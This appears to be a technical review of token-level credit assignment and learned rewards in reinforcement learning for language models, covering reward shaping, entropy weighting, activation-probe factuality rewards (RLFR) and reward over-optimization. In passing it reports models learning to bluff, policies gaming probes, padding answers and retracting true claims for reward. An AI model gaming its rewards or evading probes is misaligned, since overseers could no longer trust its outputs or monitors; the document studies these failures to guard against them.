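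### Paying for changes in the chance of success

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add rewards along the way without changing which behavior is best. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state of a task. Each action then earns an extra

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is a discount on later rewards. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. If Φ is the estimated chance that the answer will turn out right and γ is 1, each token earns the change in that estimate. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the same whatever the potential. Other added rewards can make a worse policy score highest, unless the developer knows more about the task.

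Suppose an answer has three parts and the potential of a finished answer is always 0. This table compares a wrong answer, with estimates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 before the three parts, and a right one, with estimates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Shaping total | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Right answer | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

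The intermediate estimates cancel, which leaves 0 − 0.5. All answers to a question start from the same estimate, so shaping lowers every total by 0.5 and the right answer still scores 1 more than a wrong one. This would be true even if the intermediate estimates were random numbers.

In tasks of limited length, the final potential must be zero (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026). *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes a version for GRPO that instead sets the question's potential to zero and lets the finished answer keep its score. The shaping rewards then add up to the reward model's score for that answer. If scores run from 0 to 1 and correctness adds 1 to the reward, a wrong answer with a score of 0.9 earns only 0.2 less in total than a right answer with a score of 0.1.

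Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed one, because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover a potential that changes along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 proof that extends the guarantee to changing potentials. In GRPO, scoring every answer in a group with the same version of the potential avoids the problem, because all the totals still shift by the same amount.

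That constant shift also means that shaping does nothing if a developer adds up the rewards and gives the total to every token, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. The credit has to differ between tokens. One option is to credit each part with all the reward that comes from that point on, and another is to credit it only with its own change. In this table the final reward counts toward part 3:

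| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, all later reward | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Wrong answer, own change only | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Right answer, all later reward | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Right answer, own change only | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

When a part of an answer is credited with all later reward, its credit is the outcome minus the estimate made before that part. Poor estimates make these updates noisier but not wrong on average. Crediting each part only with the change in the estimate separates the good first part of the wrong answer from the bad second part, but *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method is unbiased only if the estimates are exact. Shaping therefore preserves the comparison between whole answers, but the accuracy of a single token's credit depends on the estimates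 before and after it.

Older algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) blend the two options and train a second network, the *critic*, to supply the estimates. GRPO saves memory by not training a critic.

### Why raw scores lose the protection

Adding a process reward model's scores to the final reward can favor a long wrong answer over a short right one. Suppose a right answer has 5 steps that score 0.9 each, and a wrong one has 20 steps that score 0.6 each. If the final reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right answer gets 5 × 0.9 + 1 = 5.5 and the wrong one gets 20 × 0.6 = 12. The policy can therefore increase its reward by writing more steps that score well, whether or not they help. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also warns that repeated bonuses can favor longer attempts or delay the end of a task.

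When step scores are averaged, a model no longer gains reward from length alone, but it can still raise its average by adding trivial steps. Adding 5 trivial steps with scores of 0.99 to 5 doubtful ones with scores of 0.6 raises the average from 0.6 to about 0.80. Under potential-based shaping, a trivial step that leaves the chance of success unchanged gets no reward.

This kind of failure is older than language models. Klassen (2016), in slides on the 1999 paper, recounts how a program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles because it earned a reward for moving closer and lost nothing for moving away. With a potential based on distance, riding away would have lost as much reward as riding back gained. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures to rewards that don't come from a potential.

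### Token rewards learned from outcomes

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, produces a reward for each token without a conventional critic or step labels. It trains a second language model on the policy's answers and their right-or-wrong marks. The reward for a token is

β ln(p_trained / p_reference),

where p_reference is the token's probability under a frozen reference model. With β = 0.05, a token whose probability training doubled earns 0.035, and one whose probability fell to a fifth loses 0.080.

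These rewards add up to the same log ratio for the whole answer, which training raises for right answers and lowers for wrong ones. In shaping terms, the potential starts at zero and ends at the trained model's score for the answer. PRIME therefore adds a second assessment of the outcome rather than a constant, and that assessment can be wrong. It also requires a developer to run and keep training another language model.

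*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME was less accurate than GRPO on all six mathematics benchmarks, averaging 26.2% compared with 43.8%. (The paper prints 30.1% for PRIME, but its six scores average 26.2%.) The gap is so wide that the training setup may be partly responsible.

### Giving uncertain tokens more credit

Most recent methods are cheaper. They keep GRPO's advantage for the whole answer and multiply it by a different weight at each token. GTPO uses the token's entropy. EP-GRPO compares the entropy H with its average over the group of answers and uses the weight

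σ(5 × (H − average H) / standard deviation of H).

A token with average entropy gets a weight of 0.5, one a standard deviation above the average gets 0.99, and one a standard deviation below gets 0.01.

To justify this, Yu and colleagues took 2,460 problems that a model had solved and replaced 5% of the tokens in each solution with random alternatives. Replacing the highest-entropy tokens reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the lowest-entropy ones. They suggest that a model can often recover from an odd token in a routine calculation, but not from a change of direction at a decision point.

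He, Wu and colleagues, who developed the HAPO weighting method, give a theoretical reason: the information a token carries about the outcome can't exceed its entropy. If the model was almost certain to write "the", seeing "the" reveals almost nothing about whether the answer will be right. Entropy therefore sets a maximum for the credit a token could deserve but doesn't estimate how much it deserves.

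Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, define what such an estimate would be. Their *forking value* is the variance in the chance of success across the tokens the model might write next. It equals the probability that two random draws of the next token would differ, 1 − Σ p(v)², multiplied by a measure of how much the difference matters. For example:

| Possible next tokens | Chance of success after each | Probability that two draws differ | Forking value |
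|---|---|---|---|
| "So" (0.5) or "Thus" (0.5) | 0.5 or 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Method A (0.5) or method B (0.5) | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Method A (0.99) or method B (0.01) | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.006 |

The first two rows have the same entropy, but the choice of token matters only in the second. If p is the policy's success rate on a question, the forking values along an answer add up to p(1 − p) on average, which is also the formula for how much the policy can learn from the question. The token weights then divide a fixed amount of credit among the tokens.

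Measuring how much a token choice matters takes many continuations from each position. Zhao and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B-Base and found that, on average, a choice's importance varied little with the token's entropy rank within its answer, except in the top 0.25% of tokens, where choices mattered about six times as much. CreditFilter therefore weights tokens by rank alone. In right answers, a token's weight halves with every 10% of tokens down the ranking, to a minimum of 0.1, and in wrong answers it halves with every 14%.

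### Other measures

*Surprisal* is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token it wrote, so it can be high even where entropy is low. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses it mainly to prevent *entropy collapse*, in which the policy becomes so predictable that its answers to a question all look alike and GRPO has little to compare. Reinforcing likely tokens lowers entropy and reinforcing unlikely ones raises it, so STARE multiplies the advantage of the 10% most surprising tokens in right answers by 1.1, but only while average entropy is below a target.

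He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, measure how sensitive each token is to context. Their method, CSCR, recomputes the token probabilities of a finished answer twice, once after a prompt that lavishly praises the solution and once after a prompt that condemns it. A token's sensitivity is the larger of its two shifts in log probability. Words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore" shifted most, while digits and operators usually shifted very little. CSCR gives the sensitive tokens less credit by lowering their weights from 1 toward 0.8, then rescales all the weights in the answer to average 1.

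Gradients measure a token's influence more directly. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) estimates how strongly each token's input representation affects the probability of the final answer, and gives influential tokens more credit. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) uses how widely the model spreads its attention, and *ARCA* (2026) uses how far entropy drops after a token. CASPO (2026) instead trains token confidence to match the correctness of each step, which could link the weights to correctness in a way that raw entropy does not.

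The table shows average accuracy on five or six mathematics benchmarks. The benchmarks and training setups differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Model | GRPO | With token weights | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP-GRPO | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.1% | 22.9% | No extra samples or auxiliary model |
| EP-GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1% | 30.3% | No extra samples or auxiliary model |
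| STARE | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.1% | 54.4% | Very little, since training already computes the probabilities |
| CSCR | Qwen3-1.7B | 49.0% | 53.7% | Two forward passes per answer |
| CSCR | Qwen3-4B | 71.2% | 73.3% | Two forward passes per answer |
| GRAIL | Qwen3-8B | 57.7% | 62.0% | One forward and one backward pass per answer |

Token weights may not explain all of these gains. EP-GRPO also learns from groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and such groups made up 59% of the steps in an ordinary GRPO run. The GRAIL result comes from weighting tokens only in wrong answers. When Pala and colleagues weighted tokens in all answers, Qwen3-8B gained 1.1 points instead of 4.3. They compared these settings on the same benchmarks used for the headline result, so the larger figure is probably somewhat too high.

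### Where a choice was made and whether it was right

Entropy shows where the model was uncertain, but not whether it chose well. If a model is evenly split between 1911 and 1921, the entropy at the date is the same whichever year it writes. For this reason, He, Wu and colleagues call entropy "unsigned". HAPO, STARE, CSCR, GRAIL and CreditFilter all take the sign of the credit from the final outcome and change only its size. Giving uncertain tokens extra weight in a wrong answer therefore penalizes a good decision as heavily as a bad one.

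Letting the token signal determine the sign of the credit can make training collapse. In one experiment, He, Wu and Wang gave the model the correct answer and checked whether each token in its solution became more or less probable. For the tokens that shifted most, they took the sign of the credit from the direction of the shift. This reversed the sign for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but within about 30 updates the reward fell from about 0.8 to zero, and the model repeated words such as "the" and "but" until it reached the length limit. There was an early sign of this problem in the results from the praising and condemning prompts, where 91% to 96% of the tokens that shifted noticeably under both prompts shifted in the same direction.

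EP-GRPO does let the sign vary within an answer, through a second term based on how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model. In right answers, the term rewards tokens that have become more probable than under the reference. In wrong answers, it penalizes those tokens and rewards ones that have become less probable. Suppose training has made the false date "1921" less probable, but the policy still writes it in a wrong answer. Before normalization, this term would give the date positive credit and push its probability back up, because the sign depends on the outcome and the policy's drift, not on whether the date is correct.

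Gradient weights have a similar limitation, because GRAIL measures influence on the answer the model gave, right or wrong. Pala and colleagues also found that the weights peak near the beginning and end of the reasoning, which they attribute to how attention works rather than to what those tokens contain.

Even an exact estimate of the chance of success can fail to flag an error. Suppose the only doubtful fact in a biography is a date, and the model writes the wrong year, "1921", 98% of the time. Its chance of success just before the date is 0.02, so writing "1921" lowers that chance by only 0.02. If the model wrote the wrong year half the time, the drop would be 0.5. Credit based on these changes therefore barely penalizes a confident error. A score trained on outside labels of right and wrong could still be low at that token, which is the main argument for using an error detector as the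 reward.

Early work on fine-grained rewards got its labels from people or other models. In 2023, Wu, Hu and colleagues had annotators mark faulty spans in long answers and label the type of error, such as irrelevant text or a false statement. They trained separate reward models for different error types, and some of these models scored individual sentences or parts of sentences. In 2024, TLCR trained a classifier to tell good tokens from bad ones and used its confidence as a continuous reward for each token. Both approaches can reward some parts of an answer and penalize others, but they need labels that are much more expensive than checking the final answer.

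### Disagreements about which tokens matter

The best evidence for entropy weighting comes from an experiment in which He, Wu and colleagues trained a model on one group of tokens at a time, grouping them by whether the answer was right and whether the token's entropy was above average. Training on low-entropy tokens from right answers took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on AIME 2024 as training on high-entropy ones, and the success rate with 32 attempts was 12% lower. With tokens from wrong answers, the model improved about 1.5 times as fast when trained on high-entropy tokens as when trained on low-entropy ones.

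Studies differ in how much credit they give words like "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction. STARE gives extra credit to surprising tokens in right answers, and "but" and "instead" are prominent among them. CSCR gives less credit to "But" and "Wait" because many other words could replace them.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. When He, Wu and Wang gave sensitive tokens up to 20% more credit instead of up to 20% less, the model still did better than with GRPO, though not as well as with CSCR. Raising the credit by up to 50% or 100% increased entropy sharply and brought little improvement, while reducing it by the same amounts made training collapse. Any small departure from uniform credit may help somewhat, in which case a gain over GRPO is weak evidence that a method has found the right tokens. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) also cites earlier work which found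 that improbable tokens can dominate updates and make them unstable, which is another reason to keep the weights moderate.

Results also conflict on whether to reweight tokens in right answers, wrong answers or both. With Qwen3-4B, Pala and colleagues raised average accuracy from 55.2% to 58.9% by applying GRAIL's weights only to wrong answers, but lowered it to 53.3% by applying them only to right ones. STARE's default version changes the weights only in right answers, and it also improves accuracy. HAPO's average fell from 48.6% to 47.4% when its team removed the weights from high-entropy tokens in right answers, and to 47.2% when they did so in wrong answers.

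Zhao and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3-8B-Base. In one run, CreditFilter scored 4, 8 and 9 points higher than GRPO on MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. It also beat STARE on all three, and beat the *80/20 mask*, which trains only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in a batch, by 4 to 5 points. Zhao and colleagues argue that ranking tokens across a batch moves credit between answers, because it can keep most of the tokens in a long, uncertain wrong answer and drop every token in a confident right one.

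But CreditFilter also reduces the credit for right answers to questions the policy usually solves, and removing that feature lowered its score by 3 to 8 points. Its updates moved the policy up to 2.3 times as far as uniform ones, so part of the gain may come from faster learning. In the same number of steps, it also trained on about twice as many tokens as DAPO, an improved form of GRPO, but it kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues compared the two at equal token counts.

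Strengthening the baseline can improve results about as much as dividing the reward among tokens. Luo and colleagues compared STARE with a strengthened version of GRPO that, among other changes, skips questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this baseline averaged 49.1% without any token weights. They list 43.8% for plain GRPO, 48.6% for HAPO and 47.9% for the 80/20 mask. The comparison is rough because most of the figures for the other methods come from earlier papers with different training data.

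## The case for error detectors as rewards

An error detector trained on labels can estimate which parts of an answer are wrong, even in text that no program can check, such as biographies and legal summaries. Min and colleagues suggest that their token-level detector could supply rewards, but they didn't test this. In *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, built such a reward for individual claims. They call the method *reinforcement learning from feature rewards* (RLFR), where a feature is a concept that a model represents in its activations.

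### What activations add

A detector that reads activations is worth training only if it is more informative than the model's words and probabilities. Obeso and colleagues found that a linear probe ranked names and dates in long answers much better than token entropy did. Prasad and colleagues compared probes with the model's words. They had Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT try to repair false claims in its own answers, and a single attempt succeeded 17% of the time. The success rate rose to 34% when the model made 256 attempts and probes on its activations helped choose one, but to 22% when Gemma instead rated each attempt from 1 to 10. The probes had been trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled repairs, while Gemma rated its attempts without such training, so the gap reflects the labels as well as the activations.

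Activations can also stay informative after training has made a model's words less honest. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes models that learned to bluff on problems whose answers they could not derive. In the runs on easier problems, a probe fitted before training still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. However, the scores had shifted enough to put the average underivable problem on the "derivable" side of the original cutoff.

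In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) looked for hidden knowledge in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. In 490 arithmetic solutions, the model wrote a correct equation and then replaced it with a wrong one. A probe gave the correct equations an average score of 0.86 and the wrong ones 0.15. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the model did not retain hidden knowledge of the right answer. The low scores on the wrong equations are still enough for error detection.

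Goodfire's companion article, *Features as Rewards*, gives three possible reasons why a model would write something that its own activations mark as doubtful. The model may be uncertain whether the task calls for fact or fiction, earlier training may have rewarded fluent invention, or the part of the network that checks a fact may have little influence on the part that writes it.

### How RLFR works

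Gemma first wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the checkable claims and used web search to label each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". It checked every claim twice, and claims with conflicting labels were counted as "insufficient information". This produced about 5 million labelled claims, of which 23% were unsupported.

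RLFR trains two probes on these labels. The first divides the text into claims by predicting whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it. The second uses the activations across a claim to estimate the probability that the claim is false. RLFR flags a claim when this probability is at least 0.7.

The policy then receives the flagged claim in a separate prompt and chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it. If the claim is that Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1921, the policy can keep the date, replace it with an admission of uncertainty, or change it to 1911. It also writes a short passage that carries out its choice and fits into the answer.

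Two further probes score this repair. One estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error without adding a new one, and the other the probability that a retraction withdraws the right detail. Their training data came from about 660,000 repairs that the original Gemma made and Gemini graded. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right detail.

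The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by marks for legibility and substance, which a frozen copy of Gemma supplies. In practice, the marks mostly work as pass-or-fail tests:

| Repair | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable or badly formatted | −0.2 |
| Vague, or mentions the fact-checking setup | 0 |
| Maintains the claim, or doesn't carry out the chosen action | 0 |
| Correction with probe score c | c, kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |
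| Retraction with probe score r | 0.65 × (r − λ), with r − λ kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |

A stricter test of detail limits the reward for some corrections to 0.65. The number λ starts at zero and changes during training:

new λ = λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4).

If more than 40% of repairs are retractions, λ rises and the reward for retractions falls. If λ is 0.1, a retraction with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52, so a correction gets a higher reward only if its score is above 0.52. This comparison depends on calibration, because the scores come from different probes. If the correction probe's scores were all 0.2 too high, the policy would offer corrections when it should retract.

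The need for λ is clear from the training results. This table shows averages over three runs, with one attempt at each repair:

| Updates | False claims corrected | False claims retracted | True claims maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0% |

The percentages cover only flagged claims. The policy learned to retract claims before it learned to correct them, because retracting is easier. It also stopped defending true claims that the detector had wrongly flagged, because maintaining a claim is never rewarded, even when the claim is true.

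### The 58% reduction

Prasad and colleagues tested the trained policy on 999 new questions. In their main setup, the policy makes 32 attempts at each repair, takes the most common action and uses the attempt with the highest probe score for that action. The repair stays in the answer, and the policy continues writing after it. The number of false claims per answer fell by 58%:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction from this stage |
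|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, no repairs in the text | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Repairs left in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the repairs themselves | 7.4 | 13 points |

The last row subtracts 3.1 false claims that the policy corrected or retracted and adds 0.9 true claims that it wrongly changed or retracted. The policy was trained on the repairs rather than the original answers, so the 10-point improvement in the policy itself is a useful side effect.

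Most of the improvement therefore requires the detector to keep running after training. A developer who deployed the trained model without it would get only the 10% reduction. Repairs in the text also helped before any training. With the same detector and one attempt per repair, the original Gemma made about a quarter fewer false claims, and its total reduction was 31%. An early correction may prevent later claims from building on the mistake, or it may make the model more cautious.

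Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data gave a total reduction of 39%, in a single run. Reinforcement learning gave 57% with one attempt per repair, so using 32 attempts added only about one percentage point.

The 58% figure counts a retraction as a complete success, although a reader who asked for a date still doesn't have it. Of the false claims the detector caught, the policy corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. If only corrections counted as repairs, the total reduction would be about 47%.

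The detector's precision was 0.85 and its recall 0.56, so 15% of its flags were on true claims and it missed 44% of the false ones. Wrong repairs occasionally ruined an answer. For example, partway through explaining *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the policy generated text denying knowledge of the case and then kept retracting its own statements. About 3% of answers broke down in this way.

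The trained policy did not improve its results simply by making fewer claims. Without repairs in the text, it made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model. With repairs, it made about 59, a much smaller drop than in false claims. Most benchmark scores changed by a point or less, but MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The mathematics results are weak evidence of side effects or their absence, because the original model scored 23.3 on MATH in this setup, far below its published 83.8.

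### The same grader and the cost of its labels

Gemini supplied the training labels and graded the final results, using the same instructions and search tool for both. If it wrongly marks a type of true claim as false, the probes learn that mistake, the policy is rewarded for withdrawing such claims, and the evaluation counts this as progress. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they don't report how often Gemini was wrong. An evaluation by people, or by a grader from another company with different sources, would be more convincing.

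Using probes also made the rewards much cheaper to compute. Over the first 300 updates, the reward calculations took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors at $2.40 an hour each, or about $3,818. Grading the same number of repairs with Gemini would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone, based on 32,768 searches per update at $35 per thousand.

The $3,818 does not include the cost of creating the labels. Gemini checked each of the 5 million claims twice, in groups of ten, which took about a million requests. Grading the repairs took another 660,000. If each request cost the same as a search in the team's estimate, the labels would have added about $58,000. RLFR would then be about six times cheaper than direct grading for the first training run, rather than 90 times. Later runs could reuse the probes, as long as they still worked on the new model.

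The reasons to prefer probes to a cheaper language model as the judge go beyond money. When the team used Gemma's own ratings as the reward in an earlier version of the project, the policy made more false claims than before. They didn't repeat this experiment with the final setup.

### Reading a frozen copy

A policy trained against a detector may learn to score well on the detector without becoming more truthful. RLFR guards against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy processes the policy's text, so the policy can change its score only by writing something different, not by changing its own activations. The marks for legibility and substance rule out some unnatural text. Training also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, but this limit is fairly loose because the team replaced the reference with the current policy after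 192 updates.

The team then tested whether the probes still worked on the trained policy's activations. When the probes were used on those activations to choose among 32 repairs, the policy corrected 22.9% and retracted 32.4% of the false claims that the detector had caught. With activations from the frozen copy of the original model, the figures were 22.7% and 32.7%. A developer can therefore deploy the policy without also running the frozen copy.

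The match shows that the probes rank repairs about equally well on both sets of activations, but they could make the same mistakes on both. The improvement in Gemini's grades during training is more reassuring. The share of caught errors that the policy repaired in one attempt rose from 17% to 52%. But the probes were also trained on Gemini's grades, so this evidence has the same weakness as the rest of the evaluation.

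Other ways of training with probes may need different safeguards. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that fixed probes failed when training adjusted the model's activations directly, while continually updated probes made the model more honest.

### Over-optimization of learned rewards

Any reward learned from examples is an approximation, and training can push a policy into situations where the approximation is poor. In 2023, Gao and colleagues measured this by using one reward model in place of human judgment, training others to imitate it, and optimizing policies against the imitations. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the original reward model rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the two, then leveled off or fell.

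Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the effect of the number of labels. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence from the original policy, M is the number of labelled comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so moving the policy further stops helping once K exceeds the logarithm. If p is 0.01, the maximum gain is 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million. A hundred times as many labels therefore raises the limit by only a little over a third.

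Their experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters fit this pattern closely. RLFR learns from graded repairs rather than comparisons, so the formula may not apply to it directly. Still, the formula suggests that collecting more labels would allow only a little more optimization before the reward became unreliable. RLFR's results were still improving slightly when training stopped at 360 updates, so they don't show when that would happen.

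Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on new arithmetic problems, and using it to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when they used its score as the only reward in training, the score rose to 0.99 over 100 updates while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. The probe had partly learned to recognize the style of correct solutions, and the policy learned to imitate that style without getting the arithmetic right.

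This result is a warning for RLFR, but the methods differ. Yeung and Ramaswamy used a much smaller model and no other tests of quality, and in each round they updated the copy of the model that the probe read to match the latest policy. They avoided the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the mark from an exact checker, which limited the reward for a wrong answer to 0.1. Biographies have no exact checker, so that solution isn't available for them.

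Other learned rewards fail in similar ways. Two training runs in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) exploited their step-level rewards so quickly that the team could not evaluate the results. As a precaution, the paper follows earlier work in adding right-or-wrong labels for 10% of the data. In robotics, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports that a reward based on internal features was easy to increase, but increasing it did not make robots more successful. Updating the reward model with new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

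### Rewards for supported claims

Developers can also skip the probes and check the policy's claims with a search-equipped grader during training. The difficulty is turning many true and false claims into one reward. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses

reward = Σ (z − ε),

where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is a small cost for each claim. A claim with probability p of being correct adds p − ε on average, so including it pays whenever p is above ε. If ε is 0.1, the policy earns more by adding claims that have only a 20% chance of being right. A higher cost would discourage such guesses but also make answers shorter.

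Penalizing the share of false claims has a different weakness, because a model can lower that share by adding obvious facts. If 2 of an answer's 10 claims are false, adding 10 true ones cuts the error rate from 20% to 10%. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which trains a medical model, groups claims with the same meaning, gives more weight to those that are central to the answer, and adjusts the penalty according to how well the model did the medical task. An answer can also get a perfect accuracy score while leaving out something important, so *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) rewards answers for covering a list of points written for each question.

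Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods for training models to be more factual. None of the published results held up in full. The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results. These are the figures for biographies:

| Method | Claims per answer | Average share supported |
|---|---|---|
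| Before training | 27.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% |

FAITH has the highest share of supported claims only because its answers contain very few claims. FactGRPO made a small but statistically significant gain on a measure that combines accuracy, detail and relevance. Its main reward is S / (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with 5 supported claims out of 10 gets a reward of 0.45, and adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises it to 0.71. The full reward also includes a relevance score, but this had little influence, and 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained irrelevant claims.

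These results don't prove that the original methods fail, because Amatya and colleagues used less training than the original papers, about a tenth as much for FactGRPO. RLFR avoids the incentive to pad answers because it rewards the model for repairing a particular claim rather than for the number of true claims. But it was not among the five methods, and Goodfire has reported results for only one model.

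The study's results also depend heavily on the grader. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points, more than the difference between any two training methods. When two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand, they found that the automatic grader was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If Gemini were wrong as often when it rejected claims, about a third of the claims that RLFR treats as false would be true. Gemini's labels are probably more accurate than that, because it checked each claim twice and had a separate label for insufficient information.

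## Whether selection by uncertainty beats random selection

Two studies from 2026 found that random selection, which costs nothing, usually does about as well as active learning or better. Active learning promises to reduce the number of labels needed, which would save a lot of money because error detectors and learned rewards can need hundreds of thousands of them.

### Random pairs in online DPO

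In online DPO, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a judge compares some of them in pairs, and the policy trains on the judge's preferences before writing more. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with pairs chosen by a version of Muldrew and colleagues' full method, which selects high-entropy prompts and then the pairs with the largest preference gaps.

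Oh and colleagues trained four open models of up to 7 billion parameters on three tasks: avoiding harmful answers, giving helpful ones and following general instructions. The judges were three reward models (the weak DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer to one from the same model before DPO. They also measured the change in average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, to check whether the model was losing other abilities.

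The study covers 27 combinations of task, judge and model, with three runs of each method for nearly all of them. These are five of the combinations:

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
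| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| Instructions, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.44 | −9.50 |

Selection had the higher win rate in 10 of the 27 combinations. In six of those, training on random pairs had lowered the model's benchmark performance by more than 9 points. In the other four, selection led by at most 2 points. Random pairs had the higher win rate in all six comparisons with GPT-5 judges, which were probably the most reliable.

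Selection may therefore help where training is fragile, as with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge. Oh and colleagues suggest that it reduces the variation between runs. But the evidence is weak. An average of −9.55 with a standard deviation of 15.90 is about what three runs would give if one collapsed and the other two were fine. Selection also lost more than 9 points on average in three combinations, including one where random pairs did no harm.

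A model can collapse even when its win rate is high. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero while the win rate rose above 70%. An empty answer is harmless, so a judge of harmlessness may well score it higher. Llama-3.2-3B, trained with DeBERTa as the judge, answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

Selection was also slow, though this is a less serious objection than its failure to improve the results. One cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs, or 20.2 times as long. At $4 an hour for a graphics processor, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents. That is a large addition if a small reward model does the labelling, but less than the price of a single careful human label.

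The study tested only one selection rule, so it provides little evidence about methods such as ADPO, which labels the pairs with small gaps. It also compared models at the end of training, when each run had used about 10,000 labels, judging by the settings. Muldrew and colleagues found their gains with 512 labels or fewer, so an early advantage could have disappeared by the end of training.

### Five difficulty scores

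*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) studied supervised fine-tuning, where every example already has an answer and the aim is to save computation rather than labels. The paper tested five scores that rank examples by difficulty. The last column shows how much computation each score needs compared with fine-tuning on the whole dataset for three epochs (passes through the data).

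| Score | An example is difficult if | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The model finds the reference answer improbable | 0.11 |
| Confidence | The answer's average probability over the epochs is low | 1 |
| Variability | The answer's probability changes a lot between epochs | 1 |
| Variance of gradients (VoG) | The effect of the input words on the output changes a lot between epochs | 1 |
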